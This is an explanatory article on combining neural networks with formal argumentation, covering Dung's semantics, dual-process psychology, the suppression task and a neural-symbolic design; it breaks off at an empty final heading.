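# Argumentation as a link between fast neural modules and deliberate reasoning in AI systems

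## What are System 1, System 2 and argumentation?

Argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can draw conclusions from conflicting information. The program builds arguments for and against a claim, records which arguments attack which, and works out which can be accepted together. Most work in the field since the 1990s has started from knowledge that people have written as rules. Neural networks instead learn from examples. They take in raw material such as pixels or text and return predictions, usually without reasons that a person could check. Some researchers want to combine the two in one system, and they borrow terms from psychology to describe it, calling the network the fast, intuitive part and argumentation the slow, deliberate part.

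### Fast and slow thinking

An experienced driver can hold a conversation while steering on an empty road, but will probably stop talking to park in a narrow space. *Of 2 Minds*, the opening chapter of psychologist Kahneman's 2011 book on the subject, attributes the easy driving to System 1 and the difficult parking to System 2. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort and comes with no feeling of choosing to do it. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking that goes step by step. It needs attention and falters when something draws that attention away.

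The order in which the two operate matters for the AI analogy. On Kahneman's account, impressions and intuitions arise constantly and automatically, and people mostly believe and act on them. Deliberate thought takes over when no quick answer comes to mind, when something surprising happens, or when a person senses a mistake coming. It can overrule a first impression without erasing it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, fins at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, and it still looks longer to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Psychologists dispute how cleanly the mind divides into two. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) discourage the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which Stanovich had introduced, because they suggest exactly two systems in the brain.

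In AI, the labels are an analogy. "System 1" means a direct prediction by a neural network, and "System 2" means explicit reasoning over statements. Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2022), in *Argumentation*, use the terms roughly this way, likening a deep network's predictions to System 1 and reasoning with symbolic knowledge to System 2. The analogy starts from the fact that a network's prediction arrives quickly and without explicit reasoning steps.

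### What the numbers in a network are

"Connectionist" is an older word for work that uses neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the word refers to a movement in cognitive science that hopes to explain intellectual abilities using these networks. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. To compute a unit's activation, the computer multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds the products, and usually passes the sum through a function that keeps the result within a fixed range.

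Suppose two units feed a third. Their activations are 0.9 and 0.2, and the weights on their connections are 1.5 and −2. The weighted sum is 1.35 − 0.4 = 0.95, and the logistic function, a common choice for the last step, turns 0.95 into about 0.72. A large network repeats this kind of calculation an enormous number of times. The weights start as random values. A training procedure compares the network's output for an example with the desired output, then adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the two closer. After many thousands of rounds, the network may give the right output for examples that were not in its training data.

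The term "sub-symbolic" goes back to *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988). In a symbolic program, a concept such as "penguin" is a single token, which the program can store, compare and combine with other tokens according to rules. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, many units together represent the concept, and each unit corresponds to a feature finer than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky called these fine-grained pieces subsymbols and stressed that computation on them is numerical, not symbolic.

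It is hard to object to a network's internal reasons for an output. Suppose a network labels a photograph "penguin" and a zoologist disagrees. The zoologist can call the label false because it is a statement about the bird, but the label was computed from units with activations such as 0.72, which are neither true nor false of the bird. The zoologist could ask an engineer to change a weight, but the same weight affects the network's output for countless other photographs, so the change would alter the whole network rather than answer one bad reason. Researchers can sometimes work out what a group of units responds to, but their description is a new claim about the network and needs its own evidence.

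Smolensky, though a champion of the connectionist approach, acknowledged that knowledge in the form of statements has advantages. Many people have access to it, and different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it. His examples outside science were a nation's laws and an organisation's rules, which have to work the same way whoever applies them. With a neural network, people can have this kind of dispute only once its numbers are put into words.

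### Arguments and attacks

The standard mathematics for such disputes comes from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung set out to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. A diagram can show this with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The content of the arguments plays no role at this stage.

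A few definitions do most of the work.

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, the set contains something that attacks the attacker.
- A set is *acceptable* if it is conflict-free and defends every one of its members. The technical word is "admissible".

Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. I blames A's government for the lack of negotiations because it does not recognise I's government (argument i₁). A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either (argument a). I then says that A's government is a terrorist government (argument i₂), which would justify refusing to recognise it. So i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a.

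Three arguments make eight possible sets. Three of these fail because they contain a together with i₁ or i₂, so one member attacks another. The set {a} fails because i₁ and i₂ both attack a, and a attacks only i₁ in return. The empty set, {i₁}, {i₂} and {i₁, i₂} are all acceptable. The set {i₁} defends itself, since its only attacker is a and i₁ attacks a. The empty set is acceptable because it has no members to defend.

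Acceptability therefore narrows the options without settling on one. Dung gave several ways of choosing, of which three matter most here.

The *grounded* set is the cautious choice. One builds it by adding the arguments that nothing attacks, ruling out whatever they attack, adding any argument whose attackers have all been ruled out, and repeating until nothing changes. In the quarrel, i₂ enters the set first because nothing attacks it. This rules out argument *a*, so i₁ enters too. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Then F(∅) = {i₂}, F({i₂}) = {i₁, i₂}, and applying F again adds nothing. The grounded set is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and every framework has exactly one.

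A *preferred* set is an acceptable set that is not contained in any larger acceptable set. Every framework has at least one, and some have several. A *stable* set is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves no argument undecided. Every stable set is also preferred, but some frameworks have no stable set. In the quarrel, all three methods give {i₁, i₂}, and I wins.

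The methods give different results when arguments are more evenly matched. Dung's second example concerns Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Each argument attacks the other. The grounded set is empty, while each argument on its own forms a preferred set. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, discuss two further patterns that show where the methods differ. One is a ring in which a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a. Only the empty set is acceptable, because each argument attacks the only one that could defend it.

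In an example of the other pattern, one witness places a suspect in Leeds (a) and another places the suspect in York (b). These claims contradict each other, and both contradict the claim that the suspect was at the crime scene in London (c), which in turn attacks the claim of innocence (d).

| Case | Attacks | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarrel | i₁ ⇄ a, i₂ → a | {i₁, i₂} | {i₁, i₂} | {i₁, i₂} |
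| Nixon | A ⇄ B | empty | {A} and {B} | {A} and {B} |
| Ring of three | a → b → c → a | empty | empty | none exists |
| Two alibis | a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d | empty | {a, d} and {b, d} | {a, d} and {b, d} |

The suspect is innocent whichever witness is right, and both preferred sets include d. The grounded set leaves d out because d's defence depends on an unresolved conflict. Either result is defensible. Two witnesses who contradict each other may not be a good reason to believe anything, but it would be strange to ignore the one point they agree on. A designer has to choose a method, and that choice can change the verdict even when the arguments and attacks stay the same.

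Dung used examples to argue that a framework can be meaningful without having a stable set. Many researchers, Dung reported, took the absence of a stable set as a sign of faulty input. The same paper showed that most of the major approaches to *non-monotonic* reasoning are special cases of its theory. Reasoning is non-monotonic when new information can force someone to withdraw a conclusion, which happens often in everyday reasoning but never in classical logic.

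### What goes into an argument

An argumentation system also needs a way to produce the dots and arrows. Baroni and colleagues warn against treating the abstract theory as sufficient by itself, and describe a process in three steps. A program first builds arguments and attacks from a store of knowledge. It then selects sets of arguments by a method like those above, and finally identifies the conclusions that the selected arguments support. Dung's theory covers the second step, and *structured argumentation* covers the first by representing the internal structure of arguments.

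In the version that Dietz and colleagues describe, an argument links some *premises* to a *claim*. "An ambulance has arrived, so it will pick up a patient" has one premise and one claim. A *conflict* relation states which arguments are incompatible, usually because one denies something in the other. There are three places where an attack can land:

- On the claim. "There is no siren, so it will not pick up a patient" supports the opposite conclusion. The technical term is *rebutting*.
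- On a premise. "The ambulance has broken down, so it has not arrived" takes away what the argument started from. This is *undermining*.
- On the link between them. "The ambulance has come to collect a nurse" grants that it has arrived and does not strictly rule out a patient, but it breaks the step from the one to the other. This is *undercutting*.

The last ingredient is *priority*, a statement that one argument is stronger than another. An argument can defend against another if the two conflict and it is not the weaker one. If neither has priority, each can defend against the other, which produces a stand-off like Nixon's. Otherwise only the stronger can defend, but the two still conflict, so they can never belong to the same acceptable set. Dietz and colleagues point out that conflicts between arguments are fixed, while priorities depend on context. A rule that is usually weaker may take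 priority in particular circumstances, and a program can also include arguments about which rule has priority.

Assumption-based argumentation is another version, in which a program builds arguments from rules and assumptions, and every attack targets an assumption. Proietti and Toni (2023), in *A Roadmap for Neuro-argumentative Learning*, illustrate it with Tweety, who is a bird and a penguin. One rule lets the program conclude that a bird flies, on the assumption that nothing shows otherwise. A second rule states that penguins do not fly. The second rule's conclusion contradicts the assumption, so the argument from "penguin" defeats the argument from "bird" and the program concludes that Tweety does not fly. The rule about birds does not have to list penguins as an exception. Proietti and Toni also mention variants in which arguments support as well as attack one another, and in which each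 argument has a numerical strength.

### Bob and the light switch

A short story illustrates all these parts. Bob comes home to a dark house and turns on the hall light switch. Is the hall still dark?

Nearly everyone would answer no, yet the story does not mention the light coming on. Two pieces of common sense apply. Things tend to stay as they are, which gives an argument from persistence, P: the hall was dark, so it is still dark. Switches turn on lights, which gives an argument from cause, C: Bob turned on the switch, so the hall is now lit. The two conclusions are incompatible, so each argument rebuts the other. But people treat a cause as stronger than persistence, provided that the cause comes no earlier than the state it is supposed to change, so C has priority over P. The set {C} is acceptable because C can counter P, while {P} is not because P is too weak to counter C. The conclusion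 that the hall is lit is therefore the only one supported by an acceptable set.

In another version of the story, a power cut has left the house dark before Bob comes home and turns on the switch. Many readers will now hesitate to conclude that the light came on, because the power cut introduces a new argument, N: there is a power cut, so there is no electricity. N undercuts C, because it is compatible with Bob having turned on the switch but breaks the link between the switch and the light. By common sense, N is the stronger of the two. But N assumes that the power cut lasted until Bob reached the switch, which the story leaves open. This allows a fourth argument, H, the hypothesis that the power had come back by then. H undermines N, but neither has priority, so each can defend against the other.

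The check starts with C, the argument for a lit hall. P and N both attack C. C can defend itself against P but not against N, so it needs H, which attacks the premise on which N rests. N attacks H in return, but H can defend itself. {C, H} is therefore an acceptable set, in which the hall is lit. The check then starts again with P. C attacks P, which is too weak to defend itself, but N can defend it. H attacks N, and N can defend itself. {P, N} is therefore also an acceptable set, in which the hall is dark.

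In the first story, the lit hall is a *definite conclusion*, meaning that an acceptable set of arguments supports it and none supports the opposite. The second story ends in a *dilemma*, meaning that opposing conclusions are each supported by an acceptable set. Both {C, H} and {P, N} are preferred and stable. The grounded set is empty because each of the four arguments now has an attacker that it or its allies cannot remove without relying on the contested hypothesis.

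Suppose the story also says that Bob heard the fridge humming. Facts stated in the story take priority over guesses, so H now has priority over N. N can no longer counter H, so {P, N} is no longer acceptable, and the program again definitely concludes that the hall is lit. It has gone from a definite conclusion to a dilemma and back without anyone rewriting the rule about switches.

A dilemma differs from an *abstention*, where no acceptable set supports either conclusion. For example, the program abstains on whether Bob's garage is lit because the story gives no premise for an argument either way. Computing only the grounded set doesn't reveal the difference, since that set contains neither conclusion in either case. But the difference matters a lot to someone who has to act on the answer. Almost any information would help with the garage, while for the hall the program can show both sides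 and identify the one fact that would decide between them, whether the power was back.

Dietz and colleagues, among others, propose a design in which neural networks would supply the premises, such as "the hall is dark" from a camera image or "there was a power cut" from a text. Argumentation would then determine what follows from them.

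## Does psychology support dividing an AI system this way?

Dietz and colleagues use psychology to justify their design, not only to name its parts. They hold that people reason by arguing, and that AI systems meant to work alongside people should use a logic based on how people reason. Their case therefore depends partly on whether minds really divide into a fast and a slow part, and whether the slow part resembles argumentation. Even if both are true, that does not explain why a machine should resemble a mind.

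### How AI took up the two systems

AI researchers were combining neural networks with symbols long before they talked much about System 1 and System 2. In *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun dates the first hybrids to the 1990s. Researchers could design a special network that carried out rules, embed symbolic processing in an ordinary network, connect a neural module to a symbolic one, or use networks as parts of a larger symbolic structure. Sun complains that many of these combinations look ad hoc or fit only one task.

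Sun's remedy was to copy the structure of the mind. A 1994 book by Sun distinguished an implicit level, with subsymbolic representations, from an explicit level with symbolic ones. The two levels hold somewhat similar knowledge in different forms, and Sun argued that they complement each other. Clarion, a computer model of the mind that grew out of this work, has both levels. They overlap, so both can contribute to the same task, whereas in the design Dietz and colleagues propose, a network handles perception and an argument layer reasons about the results.

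Kahneman's 2011 book gave the idea a much larger audience. In February 2020 he joined a public conversation at AAAI, a large AI conference, with the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The moderator was Francesca Rossi, who later helped design SOFAI, an architecture with fast and slow problem solvers. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, report that Kahneman backed the view that a trustworthy AI system needs a sound reasoning layer combined with deep learning. The remarks they quote are weaker. Kahneman said that System 1 "certainly knows language" and that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols". These remarks are about people and do not imply that a machine needs a separate symbolic module. His remark about language also fits poorly with the habit of assigning everything symbolic to System 2.

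The habit of dividing AI systems this way spread anyway, and *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) cites seven works that liken neural networks to System 1 and symbolic programs to System 2. But Bengio, who had argued in a 2019 debate that deep learning could handle sequential reasoning by itself, called a 2021 talk "System 2 Deep Learning". Both sides of the argument about symbols were using the same psychology, so it could hardly settle the argument. Hamilton and colleagues also report that Kahneman remarked at a second debate, in December 2020, that the idea of two systems "may have been adopted more than it should have been".

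### What the theory claims and what critics dispute

Popular accounts contrast the two systems on many features besides speed and effort. They describe System 1 as unconscious, associative, evolutionarily old and shared with animals, and System 2 as conscious, rule-based, recent and uniquely human. A table that Jonathan Evans published in 2008 lists 22 contrasts. If all these features went together, a designer who knew one could infer the rest.

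In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh consider whether a mental process is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable, and argue that these features do not go together. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, but a theory with two types of process predicts that nearly every process has one of just two. Melnikoff and Bargh find no good evidence for this and many mixed cases. For example, an experienced driver sets off on purpose but steers with little effort.

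Sun accepts a two-part division but has similar objections to the details. Intuition can be slow, and people can partly control it. Explicit thinking may be present from the start, whereas in Evans's account it only occasionally corrects a default answer. Simulations with Clarion led Sun to conclude that implicit processes are generally faster for procedural tasks, which draw on knowing how to do something, but generally not for declarative knowledge, which is knowledge of facts.

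By 2013, Evans and Stanovich had largely given up the long list and defined the two types of process by far fewer features. A Type 1 process runs autonomously whenever its trigger appears and does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets people suppose something without confusing it with what they believe. Speed, consciousness and the rest are typical of one type or the other, but any of them can be missing. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, later replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that their criticism was aimed at a version of the theory its main proponents no longer held.

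The reply is fair, but it leaves AI with less to borrow from psychology, because an autonomous process need not be biased, associative or unable to use symbols. The narrower definition still fits the proposed design reasonably well. A trained network runs from input to output without supposing anything, while an argument layer can suppose, for example, that the power was back when Bob reached the switch, and work out what would follow. But the definition doesn't specify whether the part that handles hypotheses should be a symbolic program or another network.

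A second criticism is that the fast process can reach correct answers that the traditional account attributes to deliberation. In the textbook example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer that springs to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. On the traditional account, System 1 produces the wrong answer and System 2 corrects it. Bago and De Neys tested this order of events in *Fast Logic?* (2017), using other problems in which logic conflicts with a tempting answer. Participants first answered quickly while holding a pattern in memory, which left little capacity for deliberation, and then answered again with no time limit. Many of those whose final answer was correct had also been correct the first time.

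Defenders of dual-process theory, including Stanovich, explain logical intuitions by saying that practice can make a rule automatic, as it does with simple arithmetic, and that the rule then runs as a Type 1 process. De Neys also keeps the distinction between the two types of process, and co-wrote the reply to Melnikoff and Bargh. On his account, people may have several intuitions at once, some of them logical, and a conflict between them prompts deliberation. In an AI system designed this way, the network might already hold the right answer alongside a wrong one, and the argument layer would detect the conflict and resolve it. The designer would not assume that the network makes the mistakes and the argument layer fixes them.

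### Is slow thinking a kind of arguing?

Even if people do have a slow, hypothetical way of thinking ("System 2"), it might consist of picturing situations or estimating probabilities. The claim that it consists of argumentation therefore needs its own support.

In *Argumentation, Rationality, and Psychology of Reasoning*, the philosopher Godden (2015) directly compares theories of argument with the psychology of reasoning. According to Godden, theories of argument assume that a rational person bases views on reasons, can state those reasons, keeps track of which view rests on which reason, and gives up a view when someone produces better reasons against it. Godden uses a thought experiment to test whether the person must be aware of the reasons. Someone hears a conclusive argument while asleep, somehow processes it, and wakes up believing the conclusion. The belief is correct and the argument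 caused it, but the change of mind is hard to call rational because the person was never aware of any reason.

These requirements match the System 2 column of Evans's table and conflict with the System 1 column. Godden concludes that the norms of argument apply only to System 2. A fast process may produce reliable outputs, but its inputs do not serve as reasons for them. Once somebody tries to use the inputs as reasons, the thinking starts to become System 2.

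This seems to support the AI design, since it puts argumentation where Dietz and colleagues want it. But Godden also sees a difficulty with dividing the work so neatly. Fast processes produce judgements that can serve as premises, so a theory of argument that leaves them out is incomplete. The same problem arises in a machine. If the network classifies the hall as dark and the argument layer cannot check that output, even the system's most careful reasoning depends on a premise it cannot examine. The designer would have to supply grounds for objecting to a neural output, such as a conflicting reading from a second camera or a record of errors in poor light.

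Godden's own solution is to treat reasoning as something people do with one another. On this view, offering reasons for a belief is more an act of justifying it than a report that it was already justified. It therefore does not matter which process caused the belief, as long as the person can defend it with good reasons and adjusts it when the defence fails. A machine built on this view could take a label from a network and defend it with reasons that played no part in producing it. Those reasons might be enough for someone who wants to know whether the label is justified, but they would not give an engineer looking for a fault a faithful explanation, meaning one that states what determined the output.

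The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber connect reasoning with argument even more closely, and Dietz and colleagues rely heavily on their work. Their theory, which Mercier summarises in *Reasoning and Argumentation* (2025), is that the ability to reason evolved for exchanging reasons with other people. Dietz and colleagues infer from this that people reason through argumentation, and that it is therefore a natural basis for AI that works with people.

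Mercier and Sperber developed their theory in opposition to the two-systems picture. They find it implausible that evolution produced a general-purpose corrector that outperforms every intuition at its own task. They say reasoning is another System 1 mechanism, with the narrow job of finding and judging reasons. It does that job quickly, with little effort and largely unconsciously, but does other jobs poorly. People who reason alone mostly find support for what they already believe, or pick the option that is easiest to defend. Reasoning works better in a group whose members disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right.

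An AI system designed from this theory would be different. The part that produced arguments could itself be a fast neural network, and the designer would expect it to favour whatever conclusion it started from. A second part that argued the opposing side, and a judge with no stake in either side, would correct this bias. A single argument layer above the networks could act as the judge, but the theory gives no reason to expect one system arguing with itself to overcome its own bias. Unlike a person, though, a program can be designed to avoid the bias, by having its argument layer search for every counterargument as thoroughly as for every supporting argument.

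Mercier and Sperber also claim that every argument rests on an intuitive judgement that its conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose someone accepts that Bob turned on the switch but asks why it follows that the hall is lit. Bob can add that switches turn on lights, but the other person can accept this too and ask why the conclusion follows from both statements together. Adding premises only raises the same question again, so at some point the person has to see, without further argument, that the conclusion follows. In an argument layer, this regress stops at the rules and priorities, which a person wrote down or a program learned. The priority of causes over persistence, for instance, came from common sense. The system still depends on intuition, but the intuition is written down, so people can read it and object to it.

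### The library experiment

The best-known evidence that formal argumentation matches human reasoning comes from the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne first ran in 1989. Participants read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. They chose between three answers: she will study late, she will not, or she may or may not.

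| What participants read | Said she will study late |
|---|---|
| The essay rule and the fact that she has an essay | 96% |
| The same, and that she will study late if she has a textbook to read | 96% |
| The same as the first group, and that she will study late if the library stays open | 38% |

In classical logic, all three groups should give the same answer, because an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. The extra sentences given to the second and third groups have the same grammatical form, but people understand them differently. They see a textbook as another reason to study and an open library as a necessary condition, so mentioning the library reminds them that it may be closed.

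*Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) models these results with the kind of argumentation used for Bob's light switch. The model's designers drew its few priorities from psychology and the study of conversation. Facts stated by the experimenter are strongest, because people assume a speaker is telling the truth. Hypotheses are weakest. Anything the text mentions can become a hypothesis, because people assume that what a speaker mentions is relevant. Rules rank between facts and hypotheses, and a rule about a necessary condition beats a rule about a sufficient one.

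In the first group, the argument that she will study late starts from the stated fact that she has an essay. An opponent could suppose that she has no essay and therefore will not study, but this contradicts the stated fact and fails, so studying late is a definite conclusion. The textbook in the second group adds another possible reason to study and no effective reason against it, so the conclusion stands.

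Call the argument from the essay E. The new sentence gives the third group another argument, K: the library is closed, so she will not study there. E and K have opposite conclusions, and K has priority because it uses a necessary condition, so E alone cannot counter K. But K starts from a guess, and the opposite guess, O, that the library is open, attacks K's premise. Neither guess has priority. The set {E, O} is therefore acceptable because O counters K, and the set {K} is acceptable because K is stronger than E and can counter O. This dilemma has the same form as Bob's power cut, with the library in place of the electricity.

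The method also reproduces the other cases in the experiment, twelve in all, including some in which participants reasoned back from an observation to its explanation. Argumentation therefore does well as an account of how people withdraw conclusions, but less well as a prediction. The model explains why the figure falls, but not why it falls to 38% rather than 20% or 60%. The modellers can say that some participants never thought of the library closing and so never built K, but that would fit almost any figure below 96%. They also had to decide which condition counts as necessary. There are rival explanations too, including Byrne's own, which was that people build mental models of the possible situations and notice one in which the student has an essay but cannot study. These results don't test the division into fast and slow, because we can't tell from the percentages what kind of process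 produced the answers.

Experiments on more elaborate disputes give the formal theory less support. When one argument attacks another and a third defeats the attacker, Dung's definitions fully restore the first argument, but Rahwan et al. (2010) found that people's belief in it recovers only partly. *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* describes an experiment by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which participants chose an argument to add to an existing conversation. Whether the formal theory accepted an argument predicted their choices poorly, and a simple measure of how closely the argument related to the last thing said and to the topic worked better. The paper also describes an experiment by Polberg and Hunter in which participants disagreed about how the arguments in a dialogue related to one another, and prior knowledge could affect how they interpreted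 the arguments.

These results concern different things, since a theory could correctly predict what people judge to be true but not what they choose to say next. Partial recovery is harder to dismiss because it suggests that people believe things to varying degrees, which an accept-or-reject verdict cannot represent. People also don't seem to search for every counterargument, and one proposal uses the memory model ACT-R to select the few arguments most likely to come to mind.

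### What COGNICA's 85% means

COGNICA is a program that lets people use the library model. The user types conditional sentences in a restricted form of English, and the program builds the arguments and answers a question with yes, no or maybe. Under the four rules entered in one example, someone who uses another person's resource must compensate them unless the use was justified. A life-threatening situation justifies the use, but having alternatives makes it unjustified. If the user adds that a person used the resource in a life-threatening situation and had alternatives, COGNICA answers "maybe" when asked whether that person must pay compensation. It can show the arguments on each side in words or as a diagram.

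Kakas, who co-wrote *Argumentation*, describes a pilot experiment with COGNICA. Participants read a short text about everyday life, typically with three to five conditionals, and answered questions about it. They then saw COGNICA's answers and explanations, and could change their own answers. Their answers agreed with COGNICA's 70% of the time at first and 85% of the time afterwards. According to Kakas, participants changed their answer about half the time when they had disagreed with the program, mostly where it had answered "maybe".

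Kakas does not give the number of participants, so the percentages are hard to interpret. A rise of 15 points would be three changed answers out of 20, or 300 out of 2,000. A breakdown by answer would also help, because some agreement will happen by chance when there are only three possible answers. Agreement of 70% means more if COGNICA's answers were spread evenly than if most were the obvious "yes".

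Only the 70% figure bears on whether COGNICA reasons as people do, because participants gave those answers on their own. The 85% figure measures agreement after participants had seen the program's answer and its reasons. It shows that people were willing to move towards that answer, but not that their new answers were better, since the study compared them with COGNICA's answers and not with an independent standard. It also does not show that the explanations caused the change, because participants saw the answer and the explanation together, and the published results do not compare them with a group that saw only the answer.

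That comparison matters because people often defer to computers. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reviews evidence that people follow an AI system's suggestions even when these are wrong and they would have chosen better alone, and that explanations have done little to prevent this. But explanations do not always make people follow a system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI system that was right only half the time. Half of the participants also read plausible explanations that had nothing to do with how the predictions arose. Fewer of these participants followed the system's suggestions, even though they reported more trust in it. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, however.

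The rise to 85% has at least two readings. The explanations may have helped people reason. People mostly moved to "maybe", and becoming less certain is the right response to an explanation that points out a possibility they had missed, such as a closed library or a power cut. Kakas also observed that participants drifted towards more careful reasoning as the experiment went on. But people may also have chosen "maybe" because it is the easiest answer to retreat to when a computer disagrees. An experiment could separate the two readings by giving some participants the answer alone and others a wrong answer with a plausible explanation. If the explanations helped people think, participants would resist the wrong answers more often than the right ones.

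### A human-like design and a good one

COGNICA could agree perfectly with people and still be wrong, because people make predictable mistakes. A program that reproduced all of them would model human psychology very well but give poor advice. Kakas reports that cognitive argumentation also models the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that many people get wrong. This is evidence in its favour as a psychological model, but ordinary logic would be more useful to someone who wanted help with the puzzle.

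There is still a practical case for building AI systems that resemble the human mind. Sun argues that people should find such systems easier to understand and communicate with, but concedes that psychological realism may not matter to those concerned only with short-term applications. Researchers can test this claim on users, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the brain contains two systems. Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a reason for a decision and have that challenge affect the decision. For this, it may be enough that people can follow an argument, even if they didn't reach their own conclusions that way.

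The strongest engineering reasons for dividing a system do not depend on psychology. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give the example of a network that takes images of two handwritten digits and returns their sum. Once the digits have been recognised, ordinary arithmetic is exact and works for numbers of any size, so there is little point in having a network approximate it. Similar reasoning favours an argument layer where the rules are known and a network would have to learn them from examples, but much less so where nobody can write the rules down.

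It also doesn't follow that the two parts should be separate modules. Hamilton and colleagues reviewed studies that combined neural and symbolic methods for processing language and checked each against five goals, including reasoning, interpretability and learning from little data. The systems that compiled the logic into the network itself met the most goals.

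## How would an argument layer work on top of neural modules?

The most explicit plan for a system with two separate modules comes from Loizos Michael, a computer scientist at the Open University of Cyprus and co-author of *Argumentation*. It appeared in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European consortium of computing research institutes. In this plan, a neural module takes in raw input, such as a photograph, and returns a list of numbers. The numbers correspond one-to-one to named concepts in the argument layer, such as "bird". Arguments for and against link the concepts.

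Some concepts are *reducible*, meaning that other concepts give reasons for or against them. "Penguin" is reducible if the system has a rule for recognising penguins by their walk. An *irreducible* concept has no such reasons and can only come from the neural module. Michael wants named concepts because ordinary networks form intermediate concepts that may not match any that people use. Methods that explain a network after training can describe these intermediate concepts but cannot make them match the concepts people use.

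Tsamoura and Michael (2020), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration*, describe how information passes between the modules. The neural module computes a function n, which turns an input x into k numbers between 0 and 1. A *translator*, r, turns these numbers into statements. The symbolic module then deduces the system's answer from the statements and its stored knowledge, T, which can be written as deduce(T, r(n(x))).

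Their running example is a small version of chess, with a black king and two white pieces on a board of nine squares. For each square, the network returns eight numbers, one for "empty", one for the black king and one for each of the six kinds of white piece. The translator picks the highest number for each square and passes on nine statements, such as "there is a white queen in the corner". The symbolic module uses these to work out whether the black king can move safely, is stalemated or is checkmated. In this example, T is a set of ordinary logical rules. But Tsamoura and Michael treat both modules as black boxes, so an argument layer could replace the rules if it offered the same operations.

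### Deduction, abduction and induction

In Michael's plan, each module must support three operations. *Deduction* computes an output from an input. *Abduction* finds the inputs that would produce a given output. *Induction* revises the module.

| Operation | In the neural module | In the argument layer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | From a photograph to numbers for "bird", "over a metre tall" and so on | From those concepts to "flies" or "does not fly" |
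| Abduction | From a concept back to photographs that would produce it | From "does not fly" back to concepts that would lead to it |
| Induction | Adjusting the weights | Adding or changing arguments |

*Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020) formally defines abduction as the search for hypotheses H that are consistent with knowledge T and, together with T, entail an observation O. In an argument layer, a designer has to choose whether O must be a definite conclusion or can be just one side of a dilemma, because the two choices can lead to different hypotheses.

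Abduction in the neural module would mean producing photographs that the network would label "penguin". Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, built a version of the system with all three operations in both modules, but they note that they included neural abduction for symmetry and that it does nothing meaningful there. The system does not need it because, once the argument layer has worked back from an answer to the concepts that would justify it, ordinary training can push the network towards outputting those concepts.

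Abduction in the argument layer can be slow. Tsamoura and Michael point out that even deciding whether suitable inputs exist is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as problems grow. Their program saves time by storing each result for reuse. This works because, for example, the chess positions that lead to stalemate are the same whichever photograph the network receives.

### A bird that changes the answer three times

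Suppose the neural module can report four things about an object: it is a bird, it walks like a penguin, it is over a metre tall, and the camera is close to it. The argument layer can build four arguments from these reports.

- B: it is a bird, so it flies.
- W: it walks like a penguin, so it is a penguin.
- P: it is a penguin, so it does not fly.
- T: it is over a metre tall, so it is not a penguin.

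P has priority over B because P is about a particular kind of bird. W and T contradict each other, and normally neither has priority. But T has priority over W when the camera is close, because height is hard to judge from far away.

| What the neural module reports | Acceptable set for "flies" | Acceptable set for "does not fly" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird | {B} | none | Flies |
| It also walks like a penguin | none | {W, P} | Does not fly |
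| It is also over a metre tall | {B, T} | {W, P} | Dilemma |
| The camera is also close | {B, T} | none | Flies |

At first, no argument attacks B. When the module reports the walk, W supplies the premise that P needs. P then attacks B, which is too weak to counter it, so {W, P} is the only acceptable set that contains an answer about flying.

With the report about height, T can defend B against P, because T attacks W and P depends on W. W attacks T in return, but T can defend itself, so {B, T} is acceptable. {W, P} is also still acceptable, because W can defend itself against T and P can defend itself against B. When the camera is close, W can no longer counter T, so {W, P} is no longer acceptable and only {B, T} remains.

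T only removes the reason to think that the bird doesn't fly. The conclusion that it flies still rests on the general rule that birds fly, and a person who doubts that conclusion can see from the set {B, T} which rule to question.

The example also shows what abduction returns for "does not fly". If the object is a bird, the other three reports can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. "Does not fly" is a definite conclusion in two of them, where the bird walks like a penguin and is not over a metre tall, whether the camera is close or far away. If abduction requires only that some acceptable set support the conclusion, it also returns the dilemma case, where a tall bird with the same walk is seen from far away. In the other five combinations, the bird definitely flies.

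### Two systems as two amounts of effort

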